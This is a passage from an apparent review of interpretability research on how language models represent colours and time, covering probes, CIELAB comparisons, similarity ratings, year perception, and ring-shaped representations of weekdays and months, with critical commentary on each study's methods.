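The weights come from people who were looking at the chip, so they contain information about its colour whatever the word vectors are. Even if the 18 words had random vectors, a linear map could send $v_{\text{green}}$ to the average green and $v_{\text{turquoise}}$ to the average turquoise, which would place this chip between the two, roughly where it belongs. If the 18 categories divided the chart into an even grid of about four by four, the map would explain about $1 - 1/4^2 \approx 0.94$ of the variance. Real colour categories are uneven, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily be high enough to account for most of the scores in the table.

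The control task does not detect this. Abdou and colleagues swapped the CIELAB codes between individual chips, so chips that everyone calls green got unrelated colours. No map can predict such codes for held-out chips from their names, so the control score stays low and selectivity stays high even for random word vectors. Hewitt and Liang's original control gave each word one fixed random label, which a probe could memorise. The equivalent here would shuffle the vectors among the words, giving "green" the vector of "pink", and test whether the map still works.

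About ten entries of the vectors were enough to explain 40% of the variance in colour, and 30 to 40 were enough for 70%. This is weak evidence that colour occupies a small part of the activation, again because all the chip vectors are mixtures of the same 18 word vectors and so span at most 18 directions in any model.

Warm colours such as red, orange and yellow match CIELAB better than greens and blues do, across models and with both methods. Abdou and colleagues connect this with Gibson and colleagues' 2017 finding that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. Warm colours tend to belong to objects that people talk about, and cool ones to backgrounds such as sky and grass, and this difference may carry over into text. For the linear map, a simpler possible explanation is that "green" and "blue" cover many chips, and a map that relies on names puts all the chips with the same name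 in the same place. The chips that people mostly call green or blue did have some of the worst predictions.

The similarity comparison avoids the naming problem on the model's side, because it uses one vector per word. A regression on these scores gives some hints about where the colour structure comes from, though the results are tentative because it covers only 18 words. Colour words that modify many different nouns matched CIELAB better, while those that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched it less well. Words that often appear in statements like "the banana is yellow" did not match it any better, although such sentences look like the most direct way to learn about colour from text.

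### Why the map scores higher than the comparison

Even without the naming problem, a linear map would usually score higher than a similarity comparison, because it can ignore most of the activation. Besides colour, the activations for "pink" and "olive" reflect how common each word is, whether it can also be a noun, and what it connotes.

Suppose activations vary equally and independently along 30 directions, and three of these encode the three CIELAB coordinates exactly. A linear map with enough training examples puts all its weight on those three directions and reaches an R² of 1. A similarity comparison has to count all 30. The squared distance between two words is then a sum of 30 equally variable terms, only three of which concern colour, so its correlation with the squared CIELAB distance is

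$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{30}} \approx 0.32$$

This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of roughly 0.2, close to BERT's score. A model that encodes colour perfectly can therefore have a low τ if it also encodes many other things.

Which result matters more depends on the claim. With a proper control, the map is the right test of whether a model contains colour information. It is too lenient for testing whether the model's colour space resembles the human one, because training the map can itself produce the resemblance. A map also needs far more than 18 example words to pick out a few colour directions among a thousand or more.

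### Invented colour names

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, took a far larger set of names from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a colour. The set pairs 953,522 colours with English names of up to five words. Each name has its own vector, so this test does not mix people's naming data into the vectors as the chip averages did. The researchers scored the names for subjectivity (high for "mathematically perfect purple") and for concreteness (high for "red pine brown", low for "mysterious skyscape"). They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with fastText as a baseline.

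The linear map now did much worse, and its score fell further as the names became more subjective. FastText again did well, perhaps because it builds words from letter sequences and so copes better with unusual names. About 43% of the names contain a colour word, but this made surprisingly little difference. With BERT-large, the average regression score was 0.401 for names with a colour word and 0.381 for the rest.

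Among yellows, the map scored 0.811 on sun names and 0.737 on banana names, but only 0.453 on sun, banana and taxi names together. The map seems to work best when the names share an anchor word and the other words adjust it.

Loyola and colleagues infer that models may need grounding, meaning experience of the colours themselves, to handle such names. But nobody could guess the exact shade of "mysterious skyscape" from its name, so part of the drop comes from the names rather than the models. Testing people on the same names would help show how large that part is.

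The researchers also tested whether the models could relate two colour names without colour coordinates. They showed a model several completed comparisons, such as one name being "darker than" another, and asked it to fill in the missing comparative for a new pair. The models often ranked the right one first out of 81 comparatives, and subjective names were no harder. This may mean that models store relations between shades that a single linear map can't recover. But if a few comparatives, such as "darker" and "lighter", are much more common than the others, a model could also do well by favouring them.

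Colour is also a weak point in how language models represent words for objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), a language model's representations matched 52.4% of people's judgements about which objects are alike, against a ceiling of 67.7% set by agreement between people. The representations failed most often where people had judged by colour, and the seven features with the highest failure rates were all colours, including yellow, green and "sand-colored".

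### Colour descriptions in many languages

The models in these colour studies were old by 2026. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, moved to newer ones: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, and PaliGemma2 3B, which also accepts images. They used three datasets:

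- 8,521 mostly plain descriptions such as "dark green", in ten languages, more than half of them in English;
- 21,364 creative names from ColorNames, in six languages;
- 122 Munsell chips.

They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a description and compared similarities layer by layer. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), first turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between two descriptions into a similarity,

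$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the median distance. It then does the same for CIELAB, subtracts the average similarities from both tables, scales the tables to the same size, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Two identical tables score 1. Unrelated ones should score close to 0. Like Kendall's τ, CKA involves no training on colours.

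Sample size affects CKA, so the researchers also drew five random samples of 122 English descriptions, to match the number of Munsell chips. In the table, the three columns after the model's name give averages over these samples. The last two columns split the English descriptions by whether they contain a basic colour term, one of eleven common words such as "red" or "grey".

| Model | Peak CKA | Layer of peak | CKA at last layer | Peak with basic term | Peak without |
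|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 4.4 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The match with CIELAB is weak everywhere and weaker still at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues describe a "perceptual window" in the early and intermediate layers, which closes as the model shifts to predicting the next word. The table supports the late decline more clearly than it supports a window across those earlier layers. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the match peaks at layer 0, which consists of fixed token vectors, before any attention or MLP computation. Averaging these vectors is much like averaging static word vectors, so the best match in these three models comes from something close to fastText, and the later layers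 only reduce it. Only in the Gemma models do the first layers improve the match.

Shared tokens could also produce some of the match with CIELAB at layer 0, without any colour structure. "Dark green" and "bright green" share a token, so their average vectors are similar, and their colours are similar because both are greens. Even random token vectors would therefore match CIELAB to some extent, and more closely for descriptions that reuse a few common colour words. This may largely explain why descriptions with a basic colour term score about four times as high as those without one. Testing the same descriptions with random token vectors would show how much of the match comes from shared tokens. In the 2023 study of invented names, including a colour word made little difference to the linear map's results. A linear map can learn separate colours for "banana" and "skyscape", whereas a similarity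 comparison gives a high score only if descriptions of similar colours already have similar vectors.

The size of the drop towards the last layer also depends on the sample. The match falls by about 80% with the full English set, but by between a third and two thirds with the samples of 122. The choice of tokens matters too. When the researchers used only the last token of each description instead of the average, the peak fell from 0.22 to 0.04 in Mistral but rose from 0.19 to 0.23 in Qwen. CKA can also fall without any loss of colour information. If a few directions come to dominate the activations in late layers, they will dominate every distance too, and the match with CIELAB closely tracked how evenly the activations spread over different directions.

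The researchers took the same colours described in two languages and computed CKA between the two sets of activations. Averaged over pairs of languages, CKA was between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0 and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. The decline was not steady in Gemma 2 9B, where CKA fell from 0.62 to 0.13 halfway through the layers and then recovered to 0.47. The researchers conclude that models learn a colour geometry that is partly universal across languages but not perceptual. Much of the agreement in early layers could come from shared naming habits. Spanish speakers repeat "verde" in "verde oscuro" and "verde claro" where English speakers repeat "green" in "dark green" and "light green", so even random token vectors would group these colours alike in both languages.

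The researchers also claim that the match with CIELAB predicts how well the activations work for colour tasks. They trained linear probes on tasks such as sorting descriptions into warm and cool colours, and report that Mistral reached 96.7% at layer 6, where its match with CIELAB peaks. But in their tables for English descriptions, the match peaks at layer 0. The 96.7% is also unsurprising, since a probe can learn that "red" is warm and "blue" is cool, and 62% of the English descriptions contain a basic colour term.

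There is only weak evidence that task accuracy and the match with CIELAB rise and fall together across layers. The main correlation is 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a p-value of 0.035, which implies that it was calculated from only about nine layers. It is one of 120 correlations computed across models, tasks and measures, of which 15 (12.5%) were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. Neighbouring layers of a model are also very similar, which makes correlations across layers look more certain than they are.

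### Colours from hex codes

A web colour code such as #9B081A contains no colour word, so a model must infer the colour from the characters. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave such codes to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B and Qwen3 4B and compared the activations at the last token with people's similarity ratings rather than with CIELAB. The colours formed a clear ring when plotted in two dimensions. The match with human ratings was weak at first, peaked in the early to middle layers and then faded, but it briefly recovered in later layers of Qwen3.

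This is better evidence of a window than the multilingual study, because the match rises well above its level in the first layers. The token vectors for a colour name already carry most of the structure, but the layers have to build it for a hex code, since at layer 0 the last token reflects only the last few characters. However, the code's three pairs of characters give the amounts of red, green and blue, and colours with similar amounts tend to look similar. A model that merely converted the characters into three numbers would therefore produce much of the ring, without connecting it to anything it had learned about colour words.

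### Hues in models trained on images

Models that take images as input receive the colours themselves. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B images of a single coloured square in 100 hues, evenly spaced around HSV, a standard colour wheel for computer graphics. For each hue, they averaged the activations of the image tokens and subtracted the overall average. The results form a closed but warped loop in the order of the colour wheel, with the greens bunched together. The pattern is very similar across the three models, with correlations of at least 0.93 between their tables of similarities between hues. Researchers have also found a loop of hues in text embeddings, but the colour words in BERT showed only coarse clusters.

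Savietto and colleagues suggest that language categories warp the loop, since the bunched hues share the name "green". They leave open whether this effect comes from the language model or arises within the vision system. The bunching may also reflect human vision, because equal steps on the HSV wheel do not look equally large, and a wide stretch of it looks green to most people. A comparison with CIELAB would show how much of the bunching could be due to language.

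CIELAB doesn't fully capture human colour perception either, because people also sort colours into overlapping categories. A dark red, for example, may count partly as brown. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven image encoders with a model of 86 such categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. Rank correlations over the 330 Munsell chips ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Even with CIELAB distance controlled for, ten of the eleven correlations stayed positive, the highest at 0.47. A language model that groups colours by name could likewise resemble human colour categories more than its CIELAB score suggests. The two best encoders were trained only to reconstruct hidden parts of images, without text. Encoders trained to match images with captions scored lower, so adding language does not seem to bring colour representations closer to human ones.

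Savietto and colleagues also trained probes that detected six colours in test images with at least 99.6% accuracy overall. They then used the probes' directions to try to change the colour a model reported in photographs, for example from red to blue. This worked in only 3.7% of cases in Qwen and Gemma and 61.1% in InternVL. Using the average activation for each colour instead worked in 85% to 96% of cases. In two of the three models, then, the probes' directions separated the colours almost perfectly but had little influence on the answer.

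## What models say when asked about colours and years

Studying activations requires access to a model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI do not release for their strongest models, but anyone can ask these models questions. Using a method from psychology, researchers ask a model to rate how similar two colours or two years are, then compare its ratings with people's. The activations for colour words match CIELAB only weakly, but GPT-4's colour ratings agree closely with human ones.

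### Similarity ratings for colours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). They wrote the colours as hex codes, such as #FF0000 for red. Each prompt explained the task, gave three example pairs with people's ratings, and ended with a new pair and a blank for the rating. The three examples were always the same, so the prompts contained very little of the human data. The researchers collected ten ratings for each pair and averaged them.

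The human ratings came from an older study of 14 colours, each defined by a single wavelength of light. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with them, and the other two models had correlations above 0.6. The researchers then added colours in between to make 23 and collected new ratings from GPT-4. They used multidimensional scaling to place the colours on a map so that the distances between them matched the ratings as well as possible, and the map showed the familiar colour wheel.

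Wavelengths lie on a line with violet at one end and red at the other, so it may seem remarkable that a text-trained model bends them into a wheel. But, as with the ring of hex-code activations described earlier, the codes already do some of the bending. Their amounts of red, green and blue run from 0 to 255, so the distance between any two of pure red, pure green and pure blue is

$$\sqrt{255^2 + 255^2} \approx 361$$

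A program that only measured distances between colour codes would put green and blue equally far from red, although blue is much further from red in wavelength.

GPT-4 may also have seen the colour ratings during training, since they had been in print for decades. The results for musical pitch make this a less likely explanation for its success. Marjieh and colleagues collected the human pitch ratings themselves, too recently for the models to have trained on them. GPT-4's ratings still had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, about the same as the correlation between two halves of the human participants (0.90). GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, but its advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch, so the researchers credit its richer text training.

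The models also named the 330 Munsell chips from their hex codes, choosing from 15 colour words in English or Russian. Russian divides what English calls blue into *siniy* (darker) and *goluboy* (lighter), and GPT-4 did the same when answering in Russian. *Siniy* was its main choice for 18 chips and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so they can't explain why GPT-4's naming differed between English and Russian. Its names still matched people's less closely than the similarity ratings might suggest. In English, "turquoise" was its main choice for 46 chips, compared with only 15 for people.

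### Matching colours without labels

A model's colour ratings could correlate fairly well with human ratings if it rated reds as similar to one another and different from greens, even if it got the relations among the reds wrong. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used a stricter test. They collected ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and removed the labels. They then used an algorithm to match the colours in each model's table to those in the human table, based only on the pattern of dissimilarities.

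If $D_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity that people see between colours $i$ and $j$, and $D'_{kl}$ is the model's rating for colours $k$ and $l$, the algorithm looks for the matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight matching human colour $i$ to model colour $k$. A good matching maps pairs of colours that people find very different to pairs that the model rates as very different. The researchers ran the search 500 times, kept the solution with the smallest mismatch, and only then used the labels to check it. For comparison, they did the same with straight-line distances in RGB (amounts of red, green and blue) and in CIELAB.

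| Compared with people | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | 0 | 1.1% |

GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than CIELAB's, but the algorithm identified 85 of GPT-4's 93 colours and only four of CIELAB's. So GPT-4 does more than measure straight-line distance between colour codes. The match also depends on colour vision. When the algorithm compared ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness with ratings from people with typical vision, it matched only 7.5% of the colours.

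The low scores are harder to interpret than the high one. If the hues were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, moving every colour one step round would leave all the distances unchanged, so the algorithm could get every label wrong even though the two structures were identical. GPT-3.5's mismatches did tend to be between similar colours. The algorithm also compares the sizes of the distances, whereas rank correlation depends only on their order. This matters for CIELAB because its distances keep growing, while people may give the highest rating to any two colours that look very different. Adjusting CIELAB for this before the matching would show whether a simple formula could do as well as GPT-4.

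Models also associate colours with other concepts. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) had GPT-4 rate how strongly it associated each of 71 hex codes with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings, ranging from 0.08 to 0.93 depending on the concept. The average was well below the correlation of 0.93 between two groups of people. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that hex codes appear close to ordinary text on web pages, so a model can learn a code's associations from text alone.

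### Placing new colours in a rotated space

In all these experiments, a model could use whatever its training text contained about particular codes. Patel and Pavlick (2022) designed a test in which such knowledge is useless, described in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They gave four GPT-2 models and GPT-3 a prompt with 60 to 70 colours, each with its RGB code and name, and then a new code to name. The colours came from a list of 367. In one version, they chose most of the examples at random. In a harder version, the examples were the three primary and three secondary colours plus 57 colours from one region, such as shades of red, and the new codes came from outside that region.

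Tables of colour names and codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 could have memorised them. The researchers therefore rotated the colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around a fixed axis, which gave every name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. "Red" might now have the code of a blue, with "maroon" still close by. Memorised codes no longer help, but a model that has learned how colours relate could use the examples to work out the rotation. The researchers also assigned names to codes at random as a control, which destroys the relations too. The table gives the share of GPT-3's first answers that were correct.

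| New codes | Original codes | Rotated codes | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a different region | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Chosen at random | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

Rotation barely affected GPT-3's performance, so memorised codes do not explain its success. Without any examples, it named only 7.3% of the codes correctly. No GPT-2 model scored above 0.16. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical analysis, says the natural explanation is that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space and used it to locate the new colours.

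However, a much simpler strategy would produce the same pattern. The scoring accepted any part of the correct name, so "blue" counted as correct for "pastel blue". A model could find the example with the closest code and copy its colour word. This works just as well after a rotation, because nearby codes stay close together, and fails when the names are random. It works to some extent even for a different region, because the examples always include "blue" and the other primary and secondary colours. The strategy requires only a sense of which numbers are close, and Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a rough sense may be enough for colours.

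When the researchers accepted only the full name, accuracy on the original codes fell to 0.19 in both versions and again hardly changed with rotation. Copying a single colour word cannot explain correct answers such as "pastel blue". But GPT-3 also got 8% of the full names right when the names were random. Guessing from the list of 367 would succeed less than 1% of the time, so something other than colour knowledge must have helped. A program that copies from the nearest example would be a useful baseline for both kinds of scoring.

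### Colour knowledge in blind people

People who are blind from birth learn about colour largely through language, so they are the closest human comparison to language models. A review, *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, reports that their conceptual knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for things that people usually learn about by sight. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that people blind from birth agree with sighted people more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and objects with functional colours, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other manufactured objects.

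Blind people also share colour associations with sighted people that nobody would teach them as facts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. So language can convey subtle relations between colours and other properties, but perhaps less strongly than sight does.

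Larger differences appear when people have to decide for themselves whether colour is relevant. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting the foods into groups. Language models may have a similar gap between knowing colours and using them to categorise objects, since the object representations described earlier matched human judgements worst where people had relied on colour.

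Correct answers about colour therefore don't show how a model uses colour internally. GPT-4 could produce its similarity ratings by turning each colour code into a name and using what texts say about the two colours, or by applying a formula more complicated than straight-line distance. Neither method requires similar colours to have similar activations. Checking whether they do would require access to GPT-4's parameters, whereas researchers studying calendar years have been able to collect ratings and examine activations in the same models.

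### Similarity ratings for years

The researchers behind *The Other Mind* had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, which came to a million ratings per model. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are closed. The others are open Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers then tested how well three measures of the distance between years $i$ and $j$ could predict the ratings:

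- *Log-linear distance*, $|\log i - \log j|$, treats years as plain numbers and makes equal gaps count for slightly less as the numbers grow.
- *Levenshtein distance* counts the characters one has to change, insert or delete to turn one year into the other. From 1899 to 1999 takes one change, and from 1999 to 2000 takes four.
- *Reference-log-linear distance* starts from a reference year $R$, which the researchers set to 2025. For two years on the same side of $R$ it is $|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j||$, and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added.

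The reference measure compresses distant years, in line with the Weber–Fechner law, which describes how human perception becomes less precise as a stimulus gets larger. The distance between 2005 and 2015 is $\log(20/10) \approx 0.69$, about 28 times the distance between 1615 and 1625, which is $\log(410/400) \approx 0.025$. The table gives R² for the seven models that have at least 8 billion parameters or whose size is undisclosed.

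| Model | Log-linear | Levenshtein | Reference (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that larger models adopt a subjective reference point around 2025 and compress time on either side of it. Other researchers have found logarithmic spacing of years in the activations of GPT-2. But the measure based on the 2025 reference point fits best in only six of the 12 models, often by a small margin, and none of the measures predicts the ratings of the two smallest Llama models. The researchers also chose 2025 themselves instead of fitting it to the ratings. They separately looked for the period in which each model rated neighbouring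 years as least alike. For the five models with a fairly clear result, it ranged from 2010 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 2024 (GPT-4o).

Another problem is that the formula for years on opposite sides of 2025 puts 2015 further from 2035 ($\log 10 + \log 10 \approx 4.6$) than from 1525 ($\log 500 - \log 10 \approx 3.9$). The measure may therefore fit partly because models rate past and future years as unlike each other, whether or not they compress distant years. For GPT-4o, the measure was the best predictor even when the prompt called the values numbers instead of years (R² of 0.65, against 0.63 for log-linear distance). GPT-4o may treat any four-digit number in this range as a year, or the measure may capture something other than time.

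The models rated future years as especially similar to one another. The researchers found the same pattern in three text-embedding models and suggest that it arises because texts mention few distinct events in those years. The models could therefore be basing their ratings on what people have written about each year, without having any internal timeline.

To see how the open models produce their ratings, the researchers examined MLP neurons that respond more strongly to a value labelled "year" than to the same value labelled "number". In several models, the average activation of these neurons is lowest at a particular year and rises towards both the past and the future. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict each of the three distances from the activation at the last token of the rating prompt. In the Qwen models, the probes predicted log-linear distance well in the early layers,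 but predicted the reference measure better in later layers. In the larger Llama models, they predicted the reference measure as well as log-linear distance only in the final layers. The researchers interpret this as the models gradually constructing time from numbers.

That interpretation is uncertain because the probe reads the last token of the prompt, where the late layers are computing the rating. A probe there could partly predict any distance that correlates with the rating, so the reference measure may rise because of the answer the model is about to give. Probing at the tokens of the two years would better test how the model arranges them.

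### The current year, asked in two ways

A model's answers to different questions may agree but come from different sources. For example, two tests of the current year were described earlier, one asking for it directly and the other checking which verb tense the model predicts after each year. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that after instruction training, both tests give a year within one year of the end of the training data. Someone who saw only these answers would conclude that the model has a single notion of the present.

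But the model learns the two answers at different stages of training. The tense-based year comes from pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. The researchers counted which tenses follow "In [year] there" in samples of the data for OLMo2, an open model trained in two stages. The past tense stops being the more common tense at 2020 in the first-stage data and at 2024 in the second-stage data. The two sizes of OLMo2 switch from the past tense at 2021 and 2022 after the first stage, and at 2023 and 2024 after the second, so a table of word counts would give nearly the same answer as the model.

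A model's answer when asked the year becomes reliable only with instruction training. Before this training, OLMo2-1B's answers to ten wordings of the question had a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, every answer was 2023. When the researchers repeated the training with all the dates shifted by a fixed number of years, the answer shifted by the same amount.

They also tried several ways of making the model treat a different year as the present. The table shows the results for versions of OLMo2-1B when the target year was 1988.

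| Method | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the year in the prompt, after training with such prompts | 1988 | 2022 |
| Instruction training with shifted dates | 1988 | 2020 |
| Editing weights to change the stated year | 1988 | 2023 |
| Editing weights to change the tense | 2023 | 1988 |

The weight edits are the clearest evidence that the two answers are separate, because each edit changed its target answer and left the other at 2023. If both answers came from one stored date, changing that date would have changed both.

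Training and prompting can sometimes move the tense-based year too. Instruction training with dates shifted towards 2041 moved it to 2040, and a shift towards 2058 moved it to 2050. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested nine newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families by naming a year in the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B stated the named year every time, and its tense-based year moved to the named year for 53% of the targets. The figure was below 40% for each of the other eight models. It was about 1% for Qwen3.5-9B, although that model also stated the named year every time.

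## Circles and curves found for weekdays, months, years and colours

A linear probe finds only what its labels describe, so it will not reveal a ring of weekdays unless the researcher already suspects one. Researchers have therefore also looked for shapes first and then worked out what the points represent. In the best-known search, Engels and colleagues went through the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small (2019) and Mistral 7B (2023).

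A sparse autoencoder tends to spread a ring over many near-parallel entries, so the researchers sorted the roughly 25,000 dictionary entries for layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups by *cosine similarity*. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). They then rebuilt the model's activations from each group's entries alone, which removes everything else the activations encode. Finally, they plotted the results on pairs of principal components and inspected about 500 of the groups by eye.

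One group contained the weekdays, another the months and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. The weekdays and months form rings, and the years form an arc. The rings usually appear on the second and third components, because the first mostly measures how strongly the group responds. When plotted on all three components, the points look more like a cone than a flat circle.

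In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and again found rings for weekdays and months, but no other shape that was both clear and easy to interpret. They don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method misses most of them. The method could easily miss a shape that is visible only in more than two dimensions.

Anyone who looks through hundreds of plots will see some patterns that arose by chance, but the order of the days makes that unlikely here. Ignoring the starting point and the direction of travel, seven points can be arranged around a centre in

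$$\frac{6!}{2} = 360$$

orders, and only one of them is the order of the week. Even with four planes to choose from, a random arrangement would match the calendar only about once in 90 attempts. Twelve months have $11!/2$, or about 20 million, possible orders. Chance therefore can't explain the rings, although word statistics might.

### Tests for features that cannot be split

A ring is irreducible only if it cannot be split into coordinates that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or into a mixture of alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds.

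To test for independence, Engels and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. They rotated each two-dimensional plot through 1,000 angles and recorded the lowest value:

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a; b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates after a rotation. If some rotation makes them independent, $S$ is zero. To detect a mixture, they looked for the narrow band across the plot that contains the largest share of the points:

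$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The vector $v$ and the number $c$ set the band's direction and position, and $\epsilon$, which was 0.1, sets its width. In a mixture, many points lie in such a band because one of the alternatives is absent. A feature that cannot be split should have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

When the researchers ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by $S(1-M)$, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining $S$ and $M$ differently moved the months to 105th but barely changed the other two ranks.

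These scores support the claim that the features are two-dimensional, but they don't measure whether the points form a ring. Seven tight clusters scattered over a plane in any order would also score well, because knowing one coordinate would nearly always identify the cluster and therefore the other coordinate. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and don't account for how the model uses a feature.

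### Weekday and month arithmetic

To test whether models use the rings, the researchers chose a task for which a ring would be useful, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months give 144 month prompts. The table shows how many each model answered correctly.

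| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both rings but does no better than guessing, so having a ring does not mean a model can calculate with it. Llama 3 8B also has a ring of weekdays on these prompts, but its answers for some days are odd. When the starting day is Thursday, it answers "Tuesday" for every duration from one to six days, which is correct only for five days.

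Mistral's mistakes are more regular. It gets every weekday prompt right when the duration is one or two days and every one wrong when it is seven. Of its 18 weekday errors, 13 are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 month errors are one month too early. These near misses could come from working with positions on a ring, or from counting the starting day as day one, which would give an answer one day early whether or not the model's days formed a ring.

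### Moving a day round the ring

The researchers then changed the starting day inside the model. They took the five largest principal components of the activations at the day's token and trained a probe on them to output each day's coordinates on a circle. Call this probe $R$. To turn Monday into Friday, they replaced the activation with

$$x^* = \bar{x} + R^{+}(c_{\text{Friday}} - R\bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all prompts, $c_{\text{Friday}}$ is Friday's point on the circle, and $R^{+}$ converts a change in the two circle coordinates back into a change in the activation. This sets everything outside the circle's plane to its average, so the model can only learn the day from the plane. The researchers repeated this for every prompt and every alternative day or month, 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months.

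In the early layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, probably because the rest still contained traces of the old day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

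This shows that a two-dimensional plane can carry the starting day through the rest of the computation. It is weaker evidence that the model arranges the days in a ring, because the researchers trained the probe to produce one. With five components, a probe can place seven unordered points close to a circle, and swapping those points would change the answer whether or not the model had ordered them.

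A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers used a plane they had found by grouping dictionary entries in layer 8 of Mistral, without any arithmetic prompts. Within a fixed plane, a linear probe can rotate, stretch or flip the points, but it can't change their order around the centre, so the ring has to be there already. The researchers subtracted the model's score for the new answer from its score for the old one and averaged the differences, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher on average. The result was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the trained probe, which correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

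The plane from the dictionary also transferred better between layers. When the researchers applied both layer-8 probes in layer 6, the trained probe had no useful effect (0.03), while the dictionary probe worked about as well as before (−2.32). This suggests that the dictionary plane captures something more stable than the trained probe does.

They also moved the activation to points throughout the plane, including points inside the circle and well outside it. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, which is consistent with a ring but also with seven separate directions arranged in calendar order.

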